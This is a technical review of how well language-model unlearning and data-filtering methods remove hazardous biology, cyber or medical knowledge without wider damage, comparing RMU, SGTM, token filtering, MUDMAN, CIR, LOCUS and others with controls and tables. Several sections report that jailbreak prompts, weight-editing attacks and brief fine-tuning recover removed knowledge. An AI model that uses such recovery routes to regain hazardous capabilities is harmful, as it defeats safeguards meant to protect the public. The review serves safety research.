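In a test on WMDP, four methods were tuned until Zephyr-7B scored close to chance on biology and cybersecurity. BLUR here is an unlearning method, unrelated to the benchmark of the same name.

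| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Above-chance MMLU lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 0.440 | 0.581 | |
| SAUL | 0.268 | 0.251 | 0.542 | 12 |
| BLUR | 0.262 | 0.253 | 0.540 | 12 |
| Sharp Min-Max | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.535 | 14 |
| Relearning-resilient unlearning | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.414 | 50 |

The four methods look equally good on WMDP scores alone, but one of them removed about four times as much general knowledge as the others. SAUL's lead over BLUR is too small to matter, since the scores vary by 0.003 to 0.004 between runs. Choi and colleagues caution that the methods differ in several ways, so the gap to the last method can't be attributed to their multiplier alone.

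Matching methods at chance can hide differences between them, because accuracy can hardly fall any further once a model is guessing. One method may have removed just enough to reach that level while another removed far more. Relearning-resilient unlearning tries to keep the forget loss high even after small changes to the weights, so some of its extra damage may come from making the removal harder to reverse. Multiple-choice accuracy at chance would not show that benefit. A more informative comparison would match the methods where both scores can still move, for example halfway to chance, and measure how quickly the models relearn.

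Their experiment on TOFU shows that, without a match, models can have similar retained scores but differ widely in how much they forget. The combined score on three sets of retained questions, out of 100, was 72.8 for SAUL and 71.4 for BLUR. But the BLUR model still answered 36 percent of the forget questions correctly, while the SAUL model answered almost none. In the same experiment, removing the multiplier from SAUL lowered the retained score to 57.3 at a similar level of forgetting. This is better evidence for the multiplier than the comparison on WMDP, because only one component changed.

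### How a cut-off chooses the winner

Some studies set a limit on damage and rank the methods that stay within it. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, set the limit at a perplexity of 10 on retained data. Their method, GraphSU, links related training examples in a graph and unlearns the forget examples along with their close neighbors. They measured leakage, the share of prompts that still drew out something very close to the forgotten answer.

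These are the methods on the frontier when GPT-2 Medium had to forget complete answers from TOFU:

| Method | Leakage (%) | Retained perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.9 | 1.24 |
| SELU | 92.9 | 1.29 |
| GraphSU | 46.8 | 3.27 |
| GRU | 38.1 | 79.11 |

The same results produce three different rankings, depending on the limit set on collateral damage. GraphSU ranks first with a limit of 10, and SELU ranks first with a limit of 3, although it removed almost nothing. With no limit, GRU ranks first, although its model can barely predict retained text.

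Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 10 is only a practical guardrail, so they also publish the frontier without it. They report that GraphSU had the lowest leakage under every limit from 5 to 50. Its lead is this stable because moving from SELU to GraphSU lowers leakage by 46 points and adds 0.93 nats to the retained loss, while moving from GraphSU to GRU lowers leakage by only 9 more points and adds 3.2 nats.

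A model can also stay within a limit despite serious damage. One variant of GraphSU used a smaller local model to extract the facts for the graph. Unlearning with this variant raised retained perplexity from 4.30 to 9.95, just inside the limit. The F1 score on retained questions, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, fell from 72.6 to 30.3 percent. Perplexity on the retained examples closest to the forget set was 11.54, so the model would have failed if the limit had applied to them separately. A limit set relative to the intact model and applied to each group of retained material would catch such cases more reliably.

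The main comparison also includes only one setting per method, from a single training run. GRU's setting, which gave a perplexity of 79, was probably far too strong. A weaker setting that matched GraphSU's perplexity might have leaked less than GraphSU, or it might have leaked almost everything. The published frontier compares about ten trained models, and a frontier for the methods would require testing each one across a range of settings.

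### Curves over training

Researchers who train models from scratch can get a sweep with almost no extra work by testing the model at regular intervals during training. Shilov and colleagues used these sweeps to test the concern that their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), had simply produced a worse model. SGTM confines biology to a reserved part of the model and then sets that part to zero. This part consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden MLP units in each layer.

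With the reserved part switched off, the model trained on a random tenth of the Wikipedia articles on subjects other than biology, so that the rest of the model learned to work without that part. The whole model trained normally on the remaining articles. It had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7 percent of the training tokens.

The experiment compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed only articles labeled as biology. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because articles on these subjects contain biology that the labels miss. Every model trained for the same number of steps, and the losses are averages over three runs.

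At any given loss on general topics, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than both filtered models. The same was true at any given loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment. If SGTM had only made the model worse overall, its results should lie on a filtered model's curve, at some earlier point in training, because an early checkpoint is also a worse model overall. The final losses alone could not rule this out, because the finished SGTM model had a higher loss than either filtered model on biology but also a slightly higher loss on general topics.

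An older version of the method, Gradient Routing, failed this test. It blocks the training signal in a way that also disturbs the rest of the model. Its curve was close to the weak filter's, and its final losses on biology and retained text were about the same as the weak-filter model's after 20 percent of training. Someone who compared only the finished models would have seen that Gradient Routing had a higher biology loss and might have concluded that it removed more.

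SGTM also did well in a smaller test, where the goal was to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The labels missed 1 percent of the Spanish text. SGTM ended with about the same loss on English that a model trained without the labeled Spanish had reached 80 percent of the way through its training. But its loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. The Wikipedia results were similar when the target was military topics instead of biology.

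### Ruling out superficial failures

To recalibrate the output probabilities after zeroing the reserved part, Shilov and colleagues added one adjustable number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They trained these numbers, with the rest of the model fixed, to minimize

biology loss + 100 × retained loss

The large weight on the retained loss keeps the correction from improving biology at the expense of everything else. The filtered models received the same correction, so SGTM got no special help. The correction can make "enzyme" more likely everywhere, but it can't teach the model where the word belongs. The biology loss after the correction is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than the raw loss.

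The broad rise in the plot of per-token loss doesn't rule out general degradation, because a generally worse model would also predict biology worse throughout. The curves provide the evidence against general degradation.

### Relearning from undertrained checkpoints

General degradation could also explain why a model is slow to relearn the target. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model. That took 50 steps after RMU, 325 with the weak filter, and 350 with either SGTM or the strict filter. The SGTM model was slightly worse on general topics, and it might have learned more slowly for that reason alone.

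The controls were unfinished versions of the two filtered models whose loss on general topics was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher. They came from step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. When the fine-tuning was repeated with these models, SGTM needed about as many steps as the undertrained weak-filter model, and for roughly the first 100 steps it had a higher biology loss than the undertrained strict-filter model.

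SGTM still kept up with the weak filter when general loss was equal, so having a worse model to begin with cannot be the only reason it kept up. But every model in the control lacked biology and was also slightly undertrained or damaged, so the experiment does not show how much general damage slows relearning. Testing an unfiltered model with the same general loss, but with its biology knowledge suppressed by another method, would help to answer that.

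The match also covered only general topics, and SGTM's loss on medicine and chemistry differed from that of the filtered models. The unfinished models missed some of the last phase of training, when the falling learning rate usually lowers the loss, so filtered models trained to the end of a shorter schedule would be a cleaner control.

One result counts slightly against SGTM. Early in fine-tuning, its biology loss fell faster than the undertrained weak-filter model's, though the two later converged. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

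### Converting loss into training compute

The curves show that SGTM removed capabilities more selectively, but they don't provide a common unit for removal and damage. A 0.1-nat rise in loss is not equally serious on biology and history, because some text is harder to predict and each further improvement takes more training than the last. Shilov and colleagues and a later study of medical text therefore convert losses into training compute.

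The conversion starts with several unfiltered models of different sizes. For one kind of text, their losses roughly follow a power law:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and b are constants fitted to that kind of text. Solving for C gives the compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach a given loss:

C_equivalent = (a / loss)^(1/b)

If the edited model used compute C, its slowdown is C / C_equivalent. When the intact model used the same compute, this simplifies to

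slowdown = (loss of edited model / loss of intact model)^(1/b)

Suppose b is 0.1 and the intact model has a loss of 3.0. An edited model with a loss of 3.3 has a slowdown of 1.1^10, or 2.6, which means it predicts this text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 2.6 times less compute. A loss of 4.5 gives a slowdown of 58.

Measuring damage as a slowdown allows a direct comparison between a removal method and general degradation. An unfiltered model trained with a twentieth of the compute has a slowdown of 20 on every kind of text, but a selective removal should cause a large slowdown on the target and a slowdown close to 1 elsewhere.

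Shilov and colleagues report a penalty, the percentage of compute that the loss implies the model has wasted. A penalty of 95 percent is a slowdown of 20. Converted in this way, their results on Wikipedia are:

| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| General topics | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

Values below 1 mean that the filtered models predicted general topics better than the intact model did. The filtered models had used the training steps freed by filtering to train on more text about those topics. SGTM's figure for general topics corresponds to a 5 percent penalty, though the paper also gives it as 6 percent.

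Dividing the slowdown on biology by the slowdown on related subjects gives about 19 for the weak filter, 8 for the strict filter and 62 for SGTM. The strict filter removed slightly more biology than the weak one but did much more damage to related subjects.

The biology slowdown of 100 is the least certain figure. The fitted models had 34 to 254 million parameters and trained on data in proportion to their size, so the largest used about 56 times as much compute as the smallest. Any slowdown above 56 therefore depends on extending the curve below the smallest model. The published penalty is also rounded to 99 percent, which could mean a slowdown anywhere from 67 to 200. Even if the biology slowdown were only 56, SGTM's ratio of biology slowdown to related-subject slowdown would be 35, still well above the filters' ratios.

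Estimates of large slowdowns depend heavily on the constant b. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.09 would raise the slowdown from 58 to about 90. The method also assumes that a model's loss reflects the knowledge stored in it, which is not always true after an edit.

Loss can also be converted into an amount of training data instead of compute, as Shilov and colleagues did in the Spanish experiment. When the labels missed 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the SGTM model predicted Spanish as well as a normal model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, only about 0.7 percent of the missed text had reached the part of the model that remained.

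### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026) report the largest slowdowns, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They wanted to remove language models' knowledge of medicine but keep their knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge that is closely related to useful knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

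Removing whole documents wastes non-medical text and misses medical sentences in documents about other subjects. Their document classifier marked 18 percent of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. They therefore trained a second classifier to judge each token in context, using labels derived from 600 medical SAE features of another language model. They filtered the marked tokens in two ways. Loss masking keeps a marked token as context but doesn't train the model to predict it. Token removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

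To compare token and document filtering, the study varied the classifiers' thresholds so that the filters removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. It then measured each model's loss on medical papers and on biology papers. At any given medical loss, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers. This is the study's best evidence that token filtering is more selective, because it covers a range of filtering strengths and compares the two methods when they have removed the same amount of medical capability.

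A stricter threshold raised the loss on everything, but larger models offset some of the increase. With enough compute, they learned most retained subjects from the text that was left, but medical text was still scarce. A comparison of filters should therefore report the compute used as well as the amount of text removed.

#### What 7,000-fold means

For the largest models, Rathi and Radford report a more than 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text for token removal and about a 30-fold slowdown for document filtering. These figures apply only to models of that size. The slowdowns grew with model size because loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute in filtered models than in unfiltered ones.

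The figure of 30 is interpolated between trained models, while the figure of 7,000 is extrapolated below the smallest one. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when data grows in proportion to parameters, the largest unfiltered model used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model with about an eighth of the compute of the smallest one tested. If the curve there were 10 percent steeper or shallower than assumed, the result would be about 5,800 or 8,800, respectively, and a larger difference in slope would change it more. The trained models do show that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model with 61 million parameters.

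The two slowdowns were also not matched for damage. Rathi and Radford set each classifier to the threshold that best balanced missed and wrongly removed text, which can make one filter stricter than the other. Some of the gap between 7,000 and 30 may come from that difference in strictness, so the threshold sweep is the fairer comparison.

Raw loss may also exaggerate the removal. A model never trained to predict a medical term can give it an extremely low probability for superficial reasons. The token correction in the SGTM study addresses this problem, and applying it here would show how much of the slowdown remains.

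A high loss after RMU can be misleading. When Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model, its loss on medical text rose to 10.73 nats, about three times as high as after token removal. Guessing uniformly among all the tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.5. Converting the RMU model's loss into compute would imply an enormous slowdown. Yet the loss fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning on medical text, and at 1.8 billion parameters the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model's performance. The compute measure can't distinguish knowledge that a model never acquired from knowledge that an edit has suppressed.

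#### Questions and graded answers

Filtering changes which tokens a model trains to predict, so loss on those tokens partly measures the filtering itself. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. Smaller models trained without filtering scored too low on these tests for a drop to be visible.

The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On the retained parts of MMLU, token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no visible effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. One would expect a small loss on biology because it is closely related to medicine, the targeted subject.

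They then fine-tuned the models for conversation and asked them common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. Token filtering reduced relevance and coherence by a factor of three or four. It reduced correctness more, though the paper gives the factor as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Document filtering had a smaller effect on all three.

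Coherence also fell, so part of the drop in correctness may come from a failure to write about medicine at all. Some answers were fluent but false, while others got stuck in loops, such as a description of bone cysts that kept repeating the word "bacteria".

As a control, the models also answered a set of general instructions that excluded medical ones. The filtered models' grades were only slightly lower than the unfiltered model's, so the incoherence was largely confined to medical questions. These grades come from a single training run, so small differences between the filtered models mean little.

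## How selective published removals have been

Most published evaluations of removals use only one or two of these comparisons. This matters because a method can look selective on the tests its inventors chose but much less selective on others.

### Selective pruning

In 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to delete a broad skill, predicting computer code, from models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by the ratio of their importance on the forget set to their importance on the retain set. They tried four measures of importance, including how often a neuron is active and how much its activation varies, and found that the mean size of the activation was the most reliable. They recomputed the scores after each round of deletions because other neurons can take over the function of deleted ones.

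The retain set was general text with most of the code filtered out. When the largest OPT model had lost 80 percent of its next-token accuracy on code, it had also lost about 20 percent on general text. At an earlier stage, it had lost 35 percent on code and 5 percent on general text. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, so collateral damage was greater for capabilities similar to the one being removed.

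As a control, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted equal shares of random neurons. They compared methods by the largest gap between the two losses at any stage of pruning. For OPT-1.3B, this gap was 59.6 points when they deleted feed-forward (MLP) neurons and 28.4 points when they deleted attention neurons. Taking the largest of 50 gaps inflates every method's score, including random deletion's, so the random baseline is needed to interpret these figures. Random deletion's largest gap depended on which text was the target, as one would expect if performance on one kind of text is more easily damaged. When the target was general text, some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than random deletion. The paper doesn't give the number of random draws.

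Removing general text while keeping code also provides a stronger test of selectivity. In both directions, the target lost more accuracy than the retained text throughout pruning, which is enough for a crossover. Pruning the largest OPT model to remove code reduced its accuracy by 80 percent on code and 20 percent on general text. In the reverse run, the loss on general text must at some point reach about 50 percent while the loss on code is still smaller. At that point, each kind of text has lost more accuracy from its own removal than from the other's, which a difference in fragility can't explain.

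They also pruned GPT-2 Large to stop it producing toxic comments, and stopped pruning when perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, the same rise that an earlier fine-tuning method had caused. The share of toxic outputs fell from 3.5 to 0.3 percent with pruning and from 4.8 to 0.8 percent with fine-tuning. This is an early equal-damage comparison, but with 1,000 outputs per model, only 3 were toxic after pruning and 8 after fine-tuning, which is too few to rank the methods.

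In a similar experiment, Llama-2-7B collapsed with little warning. The first round of pruning removed 0.5 percent each of the feed-forward and attention neurons. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5 percent to zero, while MMLU fell only from 33.6 to 33.0. After a second round, MMLU fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. The share of toxic outputs stayed at zero, so toxicity alone could not be used to tell a selective removal from a ruined model. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that they had deleted a few "critical neurons", which resemble the keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues later described.

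There is no control set of neurons matched on activation. Pruning tends to select neurons that are active on code, while a random set includes many that are barely active on it. The crossover partly compensates for this, since the neurons chosen for general text are also active.

### RMU and nearby knowledge

RMU, also from 2024, became a common baseline for removing hazardous knowledge. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), it lowered WMDP scores from 64.5 to 28.0 percent on biology and from 44.3 to 28.6 percent on cybersecurity, eliminating 92 and 81 percent of the accuracy above chance. The original version of the method, CUT, lowered above-chance accuracy on MMLU by only about 4 percent, so the removal looked highly selective.

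Later tests found much more damage close to the target. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), removing biology with RMU lowered accuracy by roughly 1 percent on MMLU and 3 percent on high-school and college biology, but by 51 percent on harmless questions closely related to the forget set. Most of this damage would not have shown up even on a retain set of school biology.

The loss on MMLU isn't small for every model. In the same study, Llama-3-8B scored 40.2 percent after RMU. Gandikota and colleagues had found a score of 40.1 percent for a model that scored 62.1 percent before the edit. The damage RMU does to general performance therefore seems to vary widely with the model and settings.

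*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) gives a more favorable picture. It finds the shortest prompt that still draws out a known answer and reports the ratio of answer length to prompt length. On biology, RMU lowered the median ratio for Zephyr-7B from 2.50 to 1.25, so the answers became harder to extract. On the chemistry part of WMDP, which was not a target, the RMU model stayed close to the original, while models edited with NPO declined.

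These findings are compatible, because a method for removing hazardous biology can spare hazardous chemistry, a different subject, while damaging harmless biology. A useful control would use RMU to remove a comparable harmless subject, such as plant biology, and measure the loss on closely related subjects. This would show whether a loss of 51 percent is typical of the method or specific to virology and similar topics.

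RMU also leaves much of the target knowledge in the model, where attackers can recover it by editing the model. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports a biology score of 61.2 percent after orthogonalization, an attack that removes directions from the model, and 53.9 percent after an attack that prunes neurons. Jailbreak prompts recover far less. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, the most effective ones raised the Llama model's target score only from 25.0 to 28.1 percent. RMU can therefore block access to harmless related facts without erasing the hazardous ones.

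### Newer methods on the same two tests

Many later methods report an improvement over RMU on WMDP and MMLU. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) changes activations while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. It lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 26.47 percent and its MMLU score from 58.90 to 58.05 percent. The model lost 92 percent of its above-chance accuracy on cybersecurity and 2.5 percent on MMLU. The scores for rival methods come from the original WMDP study, where the unmodified model scored 58.5 percent on MMLU. The two baselines differ by 0.4 points, about half the MMLU loss measured here, so small MMLU differences between the methods mean little.

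*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a null-space projection, which confines weight changes to directions that should not affect retained text. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat, this method gave lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores. The retain test used MMLU topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which makes it more demanding than the full MMLU average. The retained training text came from Wikipedia.

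Results for SAE features have been mixed. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes earlier work by Farrell and colleagues, who picked features that fire often on hazardous biology and rarely on harmless biology. Whenever one of these features was active, they set it to a negative value. RMU outperformed this method across a range of settings. The newer paper reports that a modified version of the procedure retained more safe knowledge than RMU. CRISP, another method that starts from SAE features, also retained more than RMU.

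### Preventing damage instead of repairing it

Methods such as GradDiff rely on training with retained text to undo collateral damage. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that it is better to avoid the damage, because pretraining has already brought the weights close to their best values and finding those values again takes a lot of computation.

Their technique, Disruption Masking, compares two gradients for each weight. The unlearning gradient gᵤ shows how to change the weight to worsen performance on the forget set, and the retaining gradient gᵣ shows how to change it to improve performance on the retain set. The update goes through only if the two have the same sign:

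allowed update = gᵤ if sign(gᵤ) = sign(gᵣ), otherwise 0

For a small step of size η, the effect on the retain set is approximately

change in retain loss ≈ −η × Σ gᵤgᵣ

where the sum covers the weights that the step changes. Suppose one weight has gᵤ = 0.4 and gᵣ = 0.1, and another has gᵤ = 0.5 and gᵣ = −0.2. Changing both gives a sum of 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, so the retain loss rises by 0.06η. The mask blocks the second weight, and the retain loss falls by 0.04η. With the mask, no term in the sum can be negative.

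The signs agree for about half of the weights. One batch of text gives a noisy estimate of gᵣ, so Sondej and colleagues use a running average over many batches. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for text that resembles the retain set. Masking, like repair, therefore doesn't protect knowledge that the retain data don't cover.

MUDMAN combines the mask with two other components. One trains a copy of the model to relearn the target and takes the unlearning gradient from that copy, which helps find knowledge that is still present but hidden in the edited model. The other rescales the unlearning gradients so that they don't shrink as unlearning continues.

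Sondej and colleagues compared methods for removing Python and hazardous biology from three models with 14 million to about 1 billion parameters. They ran hundreds of trials for each method and discarded any trial that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05 nats, or about 5 percent in perplexity. After unlearning, they retrained every model on the forget set and measured how much of the target stayed lost. This is a good design for comparing methods because each has the same limit on damage and its own search for the best settings.

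The MUDMAN paper reports a 40 percent improvement over TAR, an earlier method. MUDMAN's mask accounted for most of the improvement, while the other components helped in some tests but not all. TAR was tested without its first stage to make the comparison cleaner, so the result doesn't apply to the full version.

The biology experiment allowed a loss of up to one point on MMLU, but the researchers excluded all questions about biology and health, so the test could not detect the kind of damage to nearby knowledge that later studies found with RMU. The ablation compares the mask only with no mask. A random mask that blocks half of the weights would show whether agreement in sign matters or whether any restriction on the updates would have helped.

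#### The objection to one comparison

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report by Sondej and colleagues, illustrates the method with a plot of two training runs, one with the mask and one without. A commenter objected that the retain loss in the unmasked run rose so far that the model would be useless, and suspected that better settings would have prevented most of the rise.

One author agreed that slower unlearning would have let the retain training keep up better, though not perfectly, and would have taken much longer. The plot used the same retain learning rate for both runs and was separate from the main experiments. The author suggested it would be more accurate to describe the benefit as needing less computation with the mask to reach the same unlearning at the same level of damage.

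The objection is valid for the plot, which shows one fast setting and can't establish that ordinary unlearning always causes so much damage. It doesn't undermine the main experiments, which excluded any run that exceeded the limit. The commenter also thought the results on WMDP were weak. The author agreed, and attributed this to low selectivity and a forget set that overlapped little with the WMDP questions.

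#### Removing what many texts share

Two members of the team, Sondej and Yang (2025), then found in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that the mask lets some damage through. They used the update that damages one retained fact to predict which weight changes would damage another. The prediction was never exact, and harmful changes tended to fill whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. Blocking rows and columns instead of single weights reduced the ratio of damage to useful forgetting from 33 to 5 percent.

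CIR finds the directions along which the activations and gradients for the forget text vary most, on the assumption that common directions carry general knowledge. It projects out the average, along with 24 activation directions and 36 gradient directions, and computes the weight update from what remains. CIR needs no retain set for choosing what to protect, although the full method includes some retain training.

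Sondej and Yang applied CIR to Llama-3.1-8B and stopped when its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. Under the same limit, GradDiff and another method, Circuit Breakers, lowered target accuracy by at most one point, so the researchers allowed those two a 3 percent rise. They then fine-tuned each model on other facts from the same subject to test whether the removed facts came back.

After this attack, CIR had reduced biology accuracy 80 times as much as the better of the two rivals. The comparison is convincing on these measures, because CIR removed more with a stricter limit on damage. But the ratio is this high mainly because so little of the rival's reduction lasted. Accuracy on a four-option test can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches chance, so the rival's lasting reduction must have been less than one point. Dividing by a number so close to zero makes the ratio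 very unstable. Sondej and Yang also measured the reduction on only about 22 biology questions, because the attack used the other 80 percent of a set of 112.

Sondej and Yang also examined 50 unlearning runs. Forgetting that occurred before the retain loss rose by 0.1 percent survived the attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They argue that this is because the later stages break general concepts, which the attacker's training data can repair. They found the threshold by trial and error, so it needs testing on new runs. If it holds, collateral damage above the threshold would suggest that any further forgetting is unlikely to last.

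Even with a limit of 0.1 percent on average loss, loss on biology alone can rise substantially. The analysis of the 50 runs used web text on the target's general subject as retain data, but the main comparison limited damage only on Wikipedia text. A control that projected out the same number of random directions would test whether the common directions are the right ones to remove.

### LOCUS

Das and Roy restrict both where the model changes and in which directions. Their method, LOCUS (November 2026), has three stages:

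1. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps activations between them, one part of the model at a time. It keeps the parts whose activations most affect the score for the correct answer.
2. Within those parts, it finds the directions that separate hazardous from harmless questions, subtracts what they share with retained text, and projects out the rest.
3. It fine-tunes about 1 percent of the weights in the chosen parts, after removing from each update the directions to which retained performance is most sensitive.

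Das and Roy compared LOCUS with three other methods at similar WMDP scores. They averaged the results of five retained tests, each as a share of the intact model's score, with perplexity inverted so that higher is better. For Qwen3-8B:

| Method | WMDP average (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Utility kept, as published (%) | Utility kept, recalculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
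| None | 62.1 | 67.4 | 8.42 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8 | 56.8 | 14.85 | 87.4 | 79.0 |
| GradDiff | 41.3 | 60.2 | 11.20 | 91.2 | 86.9 |
| Representation-based | 42.9 | 62.5 | 9.85 | 94.0 | 91.6 |
| LOCUS | 38.9 | 64.9 | 8.91 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

The last column applies the paper's formula to the paper's own scores. The result matches the published figure for LOCUS but is lower for the other three methods, so the published averages understate LOCUS's advantage. LOCUS dominates the other three on both removal and utility. It removed 63 percent of above-chance accuracy on WMDP with a 6 percent loss on MMLU, while gradient ascent removed 60 percent with a 25 percent loss.

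The WMDP average of 38.9 percent doesn't describe any single model. Das and Roy removed biology, cybersecurity and chemistry from separate copies and averaged each copy's score on its own target. Their cross-domain test gives the full results:

| Subject removed from Qwen3-8B | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | Chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Biology | 37.8 | 61.2 | 59.3 |
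| Cybersecurity | 64.1 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| Chemistry | 64.3 | 61.0 | 38.9 |

Every pair of subjects shows a clear crossover, and the other two models showed the same pattern. General degradation or a difference in difficulty can't explain these results. However, removing biology left 99 percent of the chemistry score but only 96.2 percent of general utility, which is strange because chemistry is closer to biology than most of the general tests are. The study doesn't test harmless biology close to the target, where RMU did most of its damage.

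#### The random controls in the appendices

In their appendices, Das and Roy report a control for each model and subject, in which they applied the intervention to random sets with the same number of modules as the chosen set. When the sets were small or medium-sized, the chosen modules generally lowered WMDP scores more than the random ones did. The difference shrank as the sets grew, because a large random set is likely to include some of the important modules.

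Das and Roy describe the rank test but give neither the number of random draws nor any p-values. They matched the number of modules but not their type or size, though Li and Subramani found matching these necessary in their own work. The control also measures only the drop in the target score, so modules the model needs for everything would pass. A separate ablation partly addresses this, because replacing the chosen modules with a nonspecific set gave a worse balance between forgetting and utility than any other version of LOCUS.

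The paper has no random-subspace control, which would project out the same number of random directions from the same modules. It reports that WMDP accuracy fell to about 41 percent when LOCUS removed eight directions, but not how far it would have fallen with eight random ones. It does test the effect of subtracting the shared part of the directions. At a WMDP score of about 43 percent, this modestly raised the utility kept, from 94.8 to 95.7 percent.

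The error bars are hard to interpret because the intact model's chemistry score has a reported standard deviation of 0.4 across three random seeds. The chemistry test should contain about 82 questions, a fifth of the 408 in WMDP, so the score should vary by about 5 points if each seed selected its own test questions. It shouldn't vary at all if the seeds shared the same questions, because the scoring involves no randomness. The large effects would still be clear with wider error bars, but the differences of a point or less between subjects might not be.

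Fine-tuning also restored much of the removed ability. After 100 training steps on 100 biology questions, the LOCUS model's biology score rose from 37.8 to 58.4 percent, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. The model edited with gradient ascent recovered almost completely, to 64.5 percent.

### Questions that take several steps

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested whether models can still reach forgotten facts through reasoning. If a model must forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. The question doesn't mention France, so the model has to use the forgotten fact without stating it. Their August 2026 benchmark covers six forms of reasoning, including elimination of alternatives and backward inference from a false consequence.

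They measure removal on each form as

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

Forget quality depended heavily on the form of the question. After one method subtracted a vector of task-specific weight changes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, forget quality was 63.5 percent for simple chains of facts but 27.6 percent for backward inference. Some values were negative, meaning the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before.

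Qian and colleagues compared six methods on three models. They measured how well each method removed facts, how well the removal resisted three kinds of attack, and how much ability remained on difficult reasoning tasks. No method did well on all three measures. PALU, which makes the model uncertain about the first words of an answer, scored 93.0 percent for forgetting and 87.1 percent for robustness on Llama, but kept only 49.9 percent of the model's reasoning ability. RMU kept 99.2 percent but removed little, and the best attack recovered about three-quarters of what it removed.

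Qian and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between the three goals. The evidence is limited because the comparison shows only one result per method and model. PALU was evidently much more aggressive than RMU here, and a weaker version of PALU might have preserved more of the model's ability. Running each method at several strengths would show whether the trade-off comes from the methods or from their settings.

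Questions with several steps also make selectivity harder to measure. A model can fail the question about Louis Joseph because it has forgotten his citizenship, because it no longer knows that France is in Europe, or because it can't combine the two facts. A method that halves reasoning ability will therefore get a high forgetting score on such questions even if the model still knows the target fact. Evaluators can correct for this by asking questions of the same six forms about facts the model should keep, then comparing the two drops in accuracy. A general reasoning benchmark can reveal the damage to reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of the forgetting score comes from that damage.

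### Reduced cyber capabilities in Claude

Developers have also tried to reduce capabilities in models they sell. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had tried to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4.7. "Differentially" implies that other capabilities were reduced less, so a low score on cybersecurity tests is not enough to support the claim.

The best evidence would come from comparing two versions of a model, trained identically except for an attempt to reduce the cyber skills of one. The comparison would test both on cyber skills and on ordinary programming, the most important nearby ability because finding a security flaw and fixing a bug require many of the same skills. Misuse filters would have to be off during the tests, because otherwise the scores would partly measure what the filters block.

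An older or more powerful Claude model is a much weaker control because it differs in many other ways. A new model could score higher than its predecessor on cyber tests despite a successful reduction, if it would otherwise have improved more. A model could also score below a more powerful one on those tests without any targeted reduction. The same applies to Claude Opus 5 and any other later model.

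### Which controls each study used

The table also includes CRISP, SAUL, gradient masking and the two filtering studies.

| Study | Compared with | Nearby material tested | Equal damage or equal removal | Main comparison missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and Schoots (selective pruning) | Random neurons, reverse removal | Python against other code | Yes, for toxicity | Neurons matched on activation |
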